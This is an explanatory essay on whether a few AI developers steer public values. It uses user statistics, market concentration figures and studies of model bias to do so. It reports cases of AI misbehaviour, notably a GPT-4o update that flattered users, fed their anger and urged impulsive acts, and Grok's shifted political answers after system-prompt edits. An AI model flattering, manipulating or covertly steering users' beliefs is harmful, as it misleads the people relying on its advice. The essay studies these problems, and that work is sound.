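# How a few AI developers may steer the way public values change

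## The argument that mutual influence becomes steering

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text. People use these chatbots for work and study, and for advice about money, illness, marriage and politics. A developer is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model and decides its default behavior, which is what the model says or does when the user has not asked for anything different. A handful of developers train the models behind the most popular chatbots.

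Developers train AI models on human writing and judgments, so human values shape the models. The models' answers may then change what users think and care about. This two-way influence is called co-evolution. Some philosophers, social scientists and AI executives suspect that it is unequal enough to become steering, meaning that the developer mainly sets the direction of the influence on public values and the public can do little to correct it.

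### How a developer makes a model

A developer begins training a model by gathering an enormous amount of human writing. Software then uses this text to estimate which words are likely to come next. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. At this stage, a model can write in many voices. Early models would echo toxic opinions from their training text with little prompting, according to *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (Peter, 2025).

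Further training narrows the range. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The model first trains on examples of ideal answers. It then writes its own answers, each receives a score, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of this is fine-tuning on human ratings, which means training a model to produce answers that human raters, or a model trained on their ratings, rate highly. OpenAI combines several scores, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users, and decides how much each one counts.

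Another of those scores measures agreement with the company's model constitution or specification, a written statement of the values and rules its models should follow. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, call such documents "alignment's highest-leverage point". Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as intended. The system prompt comes last. It contains the standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model before the user writes anything. The operator can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

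### One family's question, followed both ways

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a study of cultural bias in chatbot advice, includes a test case in which an eldest child with a career opportunity in another country asks a chatbot what to do. The parents are aging and need regular support, the younger siblings cannot manage alone, and the extended family believes the eldest has a duty to stay.

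The answer could change a belief, such as whether this person's parents could find paid help nearby. It could also change an attitude, which is a view for or against a particular policy, person or practice, such as putting one's parents in a care home. Or it could change value priorities, the relative importance a person gives to goals such as achievement, security or care for others. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) stress in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that attitudes attach to one object, while values help people settle conflicts across many situations. A changed attitude to care homes affects decisions about care homes, while coming to rank achievement above care for others may also affect decisions about jobs, marriage and taxes.

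A model can affect these priorities without recommending anything. Suppose its answer lays out both sides but spends four paragraphs on the career and one on the parents, and treats guilt as an obstacle to overcome. The child still decides, but gives the career more weight. That night the child explains the decision to the siblings, perhaps in the chatbot's phrases. Evidence supports this last step. Rahman and colleagues found that people who had discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote advice about it reused words and ideas from their own conversations.

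The child can also influence the model. The child gives the answer a thumbs-up and later describes the decision on a public forum. The rating may become part of a score in the next round of fine-tuning, and the forum post may join the training text of a later model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, observe that filtering machine-written text out of the training data would not break this loop. The filter would keep the child's post because a person wrote it, even though a model had already influenced the decision it describes.

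Mutual influence alone is not steering, which requires somebody outside the conversation to set the direction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that keeps learning its user's values. Each assistant draws its user back toward what that user valued earlier. The paper finds a danger of lock-in, where people's values stay the same although circumstances have changed. This co-evolution may be harmful, but no company has chosen which values people end up with.

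### The premises

The argument that developers are in that position has six premises.

1. A few developers train the models that most people use.
2. Very many people consult those models, on moral and political questions as well as factual ones.
3. Developers choose the values that the models express by default.
4. Using a model changes the user, at least a little.
5. Small changes in the same direction add up across a population.
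6. The public has only weak means of correcting a developer.

The conclusion is that public values move where developers point them.

The argument relies on each premise. If developers did not choose the defaults, models might still change people, but nobody would be setting the direction of the change. If the public could readily correct a developer, its influence would be like that of a newspaper whose readers can cancel. And if the changes in users faded within the hour, or ran in different directions for different people, wide use would have little overall effect.

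Some parts of the argument are also better supported than others. Developers and users can be counted, and developers say openly that they choose default behavior. Whether use changes people's values is much less settled. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults either talk through a dilemma with a chatbot for up to ten minutes or read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chatbots were instructed not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. On answers that ran from 1 to 6, those who talked shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did toward personal goals such as achievement, relative to social ones such as care for others. The difference had almost vanished by the next task. The experiment also can't show what caused the shift toward personal goals. No group talked to a human, so talking a problem over with anyone might have the same effect.

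Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno come closest to stating the whole argument when they warn of the "nudging of human values in directions determined by a small number of AI developers", a form of influence for which they see no clear precedent and no established system of governance. They also note that most studies of people handing decisions to AI record what people intend or report, and few observe what they do. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill predicted that people will hand over more and more decisions to AI systems with wide discretion, and said that "a handful of AI companies" now decide how the systems use that discretion. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that even within those companies, only a handful of people may decide.

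Developers have conceded parts of the argument. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that a model which nudged people toward its own views could have "an outsized effect on society" because it talks with so many people at once. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he loses sleep over "very small decisions" about model behavior that probably reach hundreds of millions of people, Fortune (2025) reported. A month later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman described a world in which everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from them and "subtly convinces you of something", without anyone intending it. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried because he had found as a professor that people are hard to persuade. Altman hoped Cowen was right. Such admissions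 are some evidence for the argument, although the head of a company also has reasons to describe its product as world-changing.

### Why the exchange is unequal

When a developer changes how its model answers an eldest child's questions, it affects every family that asks, whereas a friend's bad advice affects one. Anthropic tells Claude that because many people send it the same message, its choices about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the more widely a system spreads, the more depends on the political institutions that determine whose values shape it.

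Users have little influence in return. A user can rate an answer, complain, use the product more or less, or stop paying. These signals all go to the developer, who decides how to interpret them.

An episode from April 2025 shows influence in both directions. Over two days, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users regardless of accuracy. The model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but a small trial group of users liked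 it, and OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

An optimist can point out that OpenAI was watching users' reactions, among other signals, and acted quickly in those three days. But the fault was obvious in almost any conversation. A slight tilt in how a model weighs careers against parents would probably provoke no outcry. Users' own ratings had also helped to cause the trouble, so giving users more influence through more clicks could make a model worse by the standards those users hold on reflection. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the remedy as giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which was again the company's own choice.

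In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) divides the inequality between developers and users into discretion, vulnerability and reliance. Developers have continuing discretion over things that matter greatly to users, including their time, attention and mental health. Users are vulnerable because they cannot inspect the training data or the tests, so they cannot check whether the system works in their interest. They come to rely on the developer as they confide more and the system adapts to them. They can change settings, withhold information or leave, but in Lange's view none of this protects them from decisions the developer makes for reasons unrelated to their welfare.

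Users who switch to a rival also lose the months of conversation and correction that made the old system useful to them, as Stanger (2026) notes in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*. Stanger's summary, that users have "no exit and no voice", is too strong, since people do switch chatbots and OpenAI did respond to complaints. It also leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Peter cites the American company Perplexity, which took a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek shortly after its release and retrained it to remove its censorship, though few individual users could do the same.

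### Deliberate steering, unintended steering and homogenization

Critics of AI companies often run together three charges that need different evidence.

Deliberate steering means that a developer shapes its model to move the public in a direction the developer wants. Peter cites several familiar examples. Reports suggested that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's posts before answering certain controversial questions. DeepSeek's model reportedly follows Chinese censorship guidelines, and Meta announced that its model would accommodate American conservatism more than earlier versions. These cases show that owners and governments can affect what a model says, or at least that they try. They do not establish that anyone set out to change public values, and Peter leaves open whether xAI intended Grok's behavior. Peter also takes frequent embarrassing chatbot outputs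 as a sign that companies have only limited control over their models.

A developer can also steer values unintentionally. It chooses training scores and rules for the sake of safety, sales or politeness, and the resulting model has a directional bias, a consistent tilt toward one side of a contested question. Users then drift the same way. Altman worries about this kind of steering, which a search of internal memos for evidence of intent would not detect. Researchers would have to measure the tilt in the model, the change in its users and the link between the two.

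Homogenization is a loss of variety in a population's views or values, and it can happen without any developer choosing the direction. Farrell and colleagues explain that models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training text and least accurate about rare ones. A society that relied on them heavily might drift toward its own average. People can also move in a common direction while remaining as different from one another as before. Rahman and colleagues report that their participants shifted toward personal goals, but the researchers detected no convergence in values or in the advice people wrote. They add that a sample large enough to reveal a shift in the average can still miss a change in the spread.

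### If the direction were good

Even if a developer's model made people somewhat kinder to their aging parents, and nearly everyone approved, users could still have a valid complaint. Lange compares developers to fiduciaries, such as trustees, who exercise judgment on behalf of people who cannot easily protect themselves. A trustee who secretly puts a client's savings into the trustee's own business has wronged the client even if the investment pays off. Lange argues that a developer can likewise breach its duties to users without harming any of them.

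Stanger gives a more political reason: "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship", and an arrangement of power outlasts its builders' intentions. A company's next owner may want something other than kindness to parents, and will inherit the same means of influencing the same users. Also, if a model has helped form people's values, their later approval of those values is poor evidence that the change was good.

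These objections go too far if they condemn every influence on values that people did not choose. Parents, schools and churches all have such influence. A chatbot cannot entirely avoid it, since an answer to the eldest child has to put something first. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that many people dislike the idea of a model that aims to make them better people. He added that those who accept this from a model whose values they share might refuse to use one whose makers hold very different views. MacAskill answered that models could help people reflect on their own values but should not promote a particular moral view. Influence is still objectionable when people cannot see it well enough to contest it and have little power to change its source, and a developer with excellent values could exert such influence as easily as one with bad values.

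## How many people consult AI models, and how few firms supply them

The first two premises of the steering argument are that few developers supply the popular models and that many people consult them. These premises are the easiest to check, because companies publish user counts and research firms estimate traffic. The figures strongly support the claim that a great many people use a small number of models, but they are weaker evidence about how often people ask those models for guidance on what to value.

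### Counting users

OpenAI told reporters in late 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and over 100 million users pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief citing Bloomberg. If each weekly user is a different person, about one in seven people alive use ChatGPT every week. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) describes this as a monthly count. The other figures below come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

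| Assistant | Developer | Users | Date | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | over 1.2 billion a week | December 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini app | Google | 1 billion a month | October 2026 | Google |
| Meta AI | Meta | 1 billion a month | May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude | Anthropic | about 245 million a month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower, an app-data firm |
| Grok | xAI | 117 million a month | March 2026 | SpaceX, in a share-sale filing |

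These counts are not directly comparable. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one because it leaves out people who use a model only once or twice a month. Companies may also count generously. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower, which applies the same method to every app, estimated 662 million. Meta has published no new total since May 2025, and its assistant is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, where people can come across it without looking for it.

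Adding up the table would also count many people twice. Salience, a marketing agency, cites estimates that 494 million people use ChatGPT, 310 million use Gemini and 86 million use Claude, with 29 million using all three. And the table leaves out Doubao, Qwen and Ernie, the assistants made by the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu, as international comparisons often do. Still, ChatGPT alone has enough users to satisfy the "very many people" part of the second premise.

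Even in the United States, only about half of adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) puts the share at 49 percent, up from 33 percent two years earlier. In Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 61 percent of adults under 30 said they used ChatGPT, compared with 19 percent of those 65 or older.

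### What people ask about

OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, Tech Digest reported. By July 2025, 24 percent of conversations were searches for information, up from 14 percent a year earlier. Information searches, practical guidance and writing together made up 77 percent of use.

Those labels describe the task and give little indication of what was at stake. The eldest child who asks about a job abroad could fall under practical guidance, next to someone who wants an exercise plan. But even a tiny share of conversations would be a large number. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in October 2025, according to Graphite, a marketing firm that studies AI use. If one in a hundred concerned a personal or moral dilemma, that would be 25 million a day.

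Surveys count people instead of conversations, which can give a very different impression. A student who asks about homework every day and about a breakup once adds little to the share of conversations about personal matters, but counts in a survey as someone who seeks advice. Some people also treat a chatbot as more than a source of answers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a study by the polling company Gallup of young people's relationships with AI alongside their online and in-person ones.

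The best evidence on political use dates from just after the British general election of July 2024, when Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They estimate that 13 percent of the electorate, or 32 percent of chatbot users, had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. Asked about their sources over the previous four weeks, only 9 percent named chatbots, compared with 54 percent for television and 36 percent for social media. Among chatbot users, however, political questions were already as common a use as work or education. ChatGPT use has grown so much since then that these figures are probably too low for an election today.

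### Measuring concentration

Similarweb, a web traffic firm, estimated that the websites of seven leading chatbots received 10.68 billion visits in October 2026. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives each one's share of the visits: ChatGPT 56.6 percent, Gemini 24.7, Claude 11.7, DeepSeek 3.5, Grok 1.9, Perplexity 0.8 and Microsoft Copilot 0.7.

Economists often condense such a list into one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add the results:

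56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,968

A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and seven equal firms would score about 1,429. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so ChatGPT accounts for about 3,204 of the 3,968 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, here about two and a half.

The same calculation for February 2025 gives about 6,040, so the market has become much less concentrated. Yet the three most visited chatbots took 94 percent of visits then and 93 percent in October 2026. ChatGPT lost share mainly to Gemini and Claude, while smaller rivals gained almost nothing. Three developers are still few enough to satisfy the first premise. Even with a lower index, the public gets little variety if these developers' models lean the same way, and the index does not measure whether they do.

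Including the missing Chinese assistants would lower the index. If they all belonged to one company and added a quarter to total traffic, each existing share would fall by a fifth, that company would hold 20 percent, and the index would be about 2,940. That is still equivalent to fewer than four firms of equal size.

### Why measures of market share disagree

ChatGPT's share can be below half or above four-fifths, depending on what analysts count. IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Sensor Tower's shares of monthly users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers six chatbots and combines website visits with mobile app sessions. The last column gives the index for each set of shares, as a range or a minimum where the smaller shares are unknown.

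| Measure | Source | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, May 2026 | Sensor Tower, in IT之家 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,030 to 3,100 |
| Website visits, October 2026 | Similarweb, in Momentic | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,968 |
| Website and app sessions, September 2026 | Graphite, in EconoTimes | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | at least 6,600 |

Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each, but adds hundreds of sessions a month to ChatGPT's total. Counts of website visits leave out people who use only the app, and Graphite estimated that 83 percent of AI use worldwide takes place in mobile apps. Sensor Tower found that the top three assistants accounted for 89 percent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps.

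The market shares of smaller products are even harder to estimate. Fortune (2026) reported that the data firm Apptopia put Grok's share of the app market at 15.2 percent in early 2026. Sensor Tower put it below 5 percent in May. Microsoft Copilot received 1.1 percent of American visits to the seven chatbot websites, but 17 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they used it. Momentic notes that most Copilot use happens inside Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft's office software.

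None of these measures isolates each developer's share of conversations about personal, moral and political questions, which would be the most useful figure for the steering argument. A programmer may visit a chatbot forty times a day to fix code, while someone deciding whether to leave a marriage may visit once. A developer could therefore lead in visits without being the main source of advice, or the reverse.

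### Above and below the chatbot

Many companies build their own products on another developer's model. Perplexity, which counts as a separate chatbot in the figures above, has offered a retrained version of DeepSeek's model. By October 2026, Google's models were handling nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) per minute for outside software, up 40 percent in three months, according to Rijo. People using that software may be consulting Gemini without knowing it. But the company that runs the product writes the system prompt, so they do not always get Google's default behavior.

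AI answers also reach people who never open a chatbot. Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Similarweb found them on nearly four in ten American searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Some of the Americans who told Pew they don't use chatbots probably read these summaries. Graphite dropped its comparison of search and chat in November 2026 because the two had become so hard to separate, according to Southern's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026).

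AI developers rely on the same few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they train on, and a few cloud companies rent out much of the computing power. Google is both a developer and a cloud company, and its cloud revenue roughly doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Xinhua reported. Such suppliers can affect who is able to become a developer, but a chip designer does not decide how a chatbot answers its users. Shared training text may matter more for values, because developers draw on much of the same public writing, and rival models could acquire similar leanings without any agreement between the companies.

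### National markets

Worldwide shares can be a poor guide to which AI models people in a particular country use. Momentic compared 18 countries besides the United States in September 2026 and found that ChatGPT led in 16. Outside China, its share ranged from 43.5 percent in Italy, where Gemini was slightly ahead, to 68.2 percent in the United Kingdom. The British shares give an index of about 5,030, well above the worldwide figure. Italy's index is about 3,964, almost the same as the world's, although a different company leads there.

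In China, DeepSeek took 73.2 percent of visits to the seven chatbots and ChatGPT took 17.7 percent. These figures understate the difference because they exclude Doubao, which Momentic describes as larger than these seven in China. DeepSeek also took 32.1 percent of visits in Russia. Chinese and British users therefore consult mostly different models, whose developers answer to different governments. If steering occurs, it may push national publics in different directions, with a few firms dominant in each country.

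### Being consulted and being believed

People can use AI models every day and still doubt their answers. Tech Newsday reported that in Pew's survey, 16 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40 percent expected a negative one. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that Gallup found wide differences in both use and trust across 37 countries. But general attitudes to AI don't reliably predict how people treat a particular answer. For example, someone who dislikes AI companies may still follow a chatbot's advice about a parent's care.

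Users tend to rate the answers they get highly. More than half of British adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family, according to a Social Market Foundation poll covered in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. Luettgau and colleagues found that 87 percent of the British voters who had used chatbots for political information judged them accurate, and 62 percent judged them politically neutral. About half thought a chatbot had influenced their perspective, while 60 percent felt no influence on how they intended to vote.

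These people had all chosen to ask a chatbot, so they probably trusted it more than the average person does. They may also have misjudged its effect on them. A voter can absorb a chatbot's framing without noticing, or credit the chatbot with a conclusion they would have reached anyway by reading a newspaper. Luettgau and colleagues describe field data linking chatbot use to people's later attitudes and behavior as "extremely sparse".

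## How developers put values into a model

The third premise of the steering argument is that developers choose the values their models express by default. They can do this through the text a model learns from, the ratings of its answers, its written constitution or specification, its system prompt, the sources it searches, and any filters on its answers.

### Five points of control

| Point of control | Who decides | Time needed for a change | What outsiders can see |
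|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer | Months, usually with a new model | Very little |
| Raters and their instructions | The developer | Weeks or months | Very little |
| Constitution or specification | The developer | Minutes to edit, much longer to train in | The full text, if the developer publishes it |
| System prompt | The developer or the company running the product | Minutes | Usually nothing |
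| Search sources and filters | The developer, its search supplier and website owners | Hours or days | Links in the answer, but not the reasons for choosing them |

Most training text comes from the internet, but developers choose which parts to include, as Schaul explains in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a Washington Post investigation. That choice can affect the advice a model gives an eldest child with a job offer abroad. A model trained on thousands of English-language career columns and few Korean family forums will probably make a better case for leaving than for staying. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, says the training text tends to reflect the values of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. Developers usually don't release this text, even for open-weight models, so outsiders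 have to guess what it contains from the models' answers.

Developers also tell the workers who rate answers what a good answer looks like. If they ask for answers that respect the user's independence, the model may learn to favor a user's career over caring for aging parents, even if nobody at the company was thinking about that choice. Workers from another culture might score the same answers differently.

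A constitution or specification is easier to inspect, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. Employees write the rules, sometimes with public input, but a new rule has little effect until the developer trains a model on it. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes the "chain of command" in OpenAI's document, which ranks OpenAI's rules above those of a company that builds a product on the model, and that company's rules above the user's requests. A user can ask for advice that puts family first, but only within the limits set by OpenAI and that company.

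Most developers keep their system prompts secret, and many instruct their models not to reveal them. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found contradictory claims about how reliably models follow them, so a published prompt is better evidence of what a company wanted than of how its model behaves.

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so their answers can change with their sources even when the model stays the same. In October 2026 the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok's search results included a Christian conservative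 voter guide in 39 percent of answers. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

Grok's picks depended on search, but the sources it found may not have determined which party it picked. A model with no information about a local race has good reason to decline to pick a candidate, and a model that can search may look for sources that fit a leaning it already has. OpenAI objected that the test used an interface for software developers and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

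### Differences between countries and companies

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; later published in npj Artificial Intelligence) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as the model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then read each description and rated what its writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. The researchers used this method because models' answers to direct questions about their opinions vary with small changes in wording. They had tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, so they could average the ratings for each position.

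Western models were relatively favorable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arabic-speaking countries were relatively critical of them. Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents. The language of the prompt also affected the answers. Prompts in Russian, for example, led to answers that were more critical of the West.

Among American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok differed most. Gemini was more favorable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. This difference fits the two companies' popular images, but the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini, which people would not have expected from the companies' reputations.

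The researchers did not try to identify causes, although the study's title suggests that creators pass their ideology on to their models. Asking one model the same thing in two languages can reveal the effect of language, but comparing Google with xAI can't isolate the owner's intent, because the companies may also differ in their training text, raters and rules. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the gap between two models could come from how strictly they grade. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation, though wide use could make them substantial.

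*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) came closer to separating the effects of the training text from those of a developer's later choices. The study tested two versions of seven small open-weight models. The base version had only been trained to predict text, while the chat version had also received further training from the developer. The study gave both versions short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked them to choose which country had acted more justifiably. It swapped the countries' order and roles to rule out a preference for whichever came first.

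The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference for or against China, but the chat version favored China at odds of about 18 to 1. Across seven pairs of base and chat models, further training moved all three Western companies' models against China and three of the four Chinese companies' models toward it.

The title again goes further than the evidence. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance about one time in eight, although a test that also considered the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence. Only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. The base versions may also have leanings that a multiple-choice test does not reveal. Even so, Qwen's chat version was built from its base version, so Alibaba's further training must have either created the preference or brought it out.

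Chinese censorship can appear as a refusal to answer or as a slanted answer. Bladon and Bent cite earlier research that documented stock refusals on subjects sensitive in China. Buyl and colleagues measured slant by comparing Chinese companies' models, questioned in Chinese, with American companies' models, questioned in English. The people the American models described much more favorably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models described much more favorably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the companies and the language differed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was more supportive of China than Alibaba's, perhaps because Baidu concentrates on the domestic market.

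### Tilts that rival models share

People also ask models to rewrite text they wrote themselves. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this rewriting changes the opinion expressed. They gave nine models from five families human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and feminism. They told the models to draft or improve a social media post while preserving the voice and meaning of the original. Software then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). If a post scored 0.70 before editing and 0.78 afterward, the model had shifted the opinion by 0.08.

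Every model introduced tilts. One of Google's Gemma models, for instance, moved posts toward "in favor" on every topic in the main test except atheism. Some of this could come from a general tendency toward upbeat wording, since the model favored both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. But political instructions also changed the tilts. When the researchers added increasingly conservative views to the system prompt, the tilt in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed. A company that runs a writing tool could therefore influence the direction of its tilt.

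Without such instructions, models from American, French and Chinese companies mostly tilted posts in similar directions. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest this may be because the companies train on much of the same internet text. If so, someone who switches to a rival's writing tool may get much the same tilt, even if no developer chose it.

The researchers also had the models state their own opinions on each topic. A model's stated opinion correlated only moderately with the tilt it introduced (r = .41), accounting for about a sixth of the variation in the tilts. On atheism, the models tended to express favorable opinions but edit posts to be less favorable. A developer could therefore make its chatbot's answers about abortion balanced and still offer a writing tool that changes what people post about it.

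### Changes to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, provides the best-documented case of an owner trying to change a chatbot's politics. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa. SpaceDaily reported that Musk had previously accused South African leaders of pushing for such a genocide. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and said someone had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. If the explanation is true, a single employee could change what Grok told the public about a political subject without the company's approval. xAI promised to publish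 Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Musk was openly involved in later changes. In June, a user complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in the United States as deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By July 6, xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and Grok now answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Grok also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction, but on July 15 it went back to a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

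Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. New England Public Media (2025) reported that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that the answer changed to low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of his.

To see whether these were isolated answers, the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The tests are good evidence that a few sentences in a system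 prompt can shift a chatbot's political answers, though not always in the direction the owner wants.

Because xAI now publishes prompts, Tsirtsis and colleagues could examine a later set of instructions in detail. X's "Explain this post" feature asks Grok for background on another user's post. The researchers tested the feature's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. They made each request five times and received three claims per answer, or 1,170 claims in all. An OpenAI model then classified each claim by the side it supported.

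When a post supported abortion rights, 35 percent of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10 percent opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, more than half of the claims agreed with it and 4 percent opposed it. After statistical adjustment, Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to agree with an anti-abortion post than with one supporting abortion rights.

The instructions contained four guidelines, and the researchers removed each one in turn. Most of the gap, about 20 points, came from a guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for bold and unconcerned with others' approval.) Without it, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The guideline does not mention abortion, so xAI may not have foreseen the effect. The audit used a reconstruction of the feature and covered only 78 posts on one topic.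 Still, removing one guideline at a time tests cause much better than comparing two companies' models.

Outsiders can run such a test only on instructions they can read. In the Convovo study of the 2026 midterms, researchers noticed additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's queries, according to Begeek. The published prompts may not include everything the company tells Grok.

### Where developers' control runs out

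Even after Musk's interventions, Grok gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones in Schaul's June 2026 test for The Washington Post. The Post asked several companies' models more than two dozen political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and had a reporter classify the arguments. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab says it built with "Christian values and conservative principles", made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

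The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, and DeepSeek's model did so in 70 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Shared training text is a more likely explanation for DeepSeek's results than Chinese censorship rules, which offer no obvious reason for its model to oppose the American death penalty, as it did. The Decoder suggests that Grok may also have learned from other chatbots' answers.

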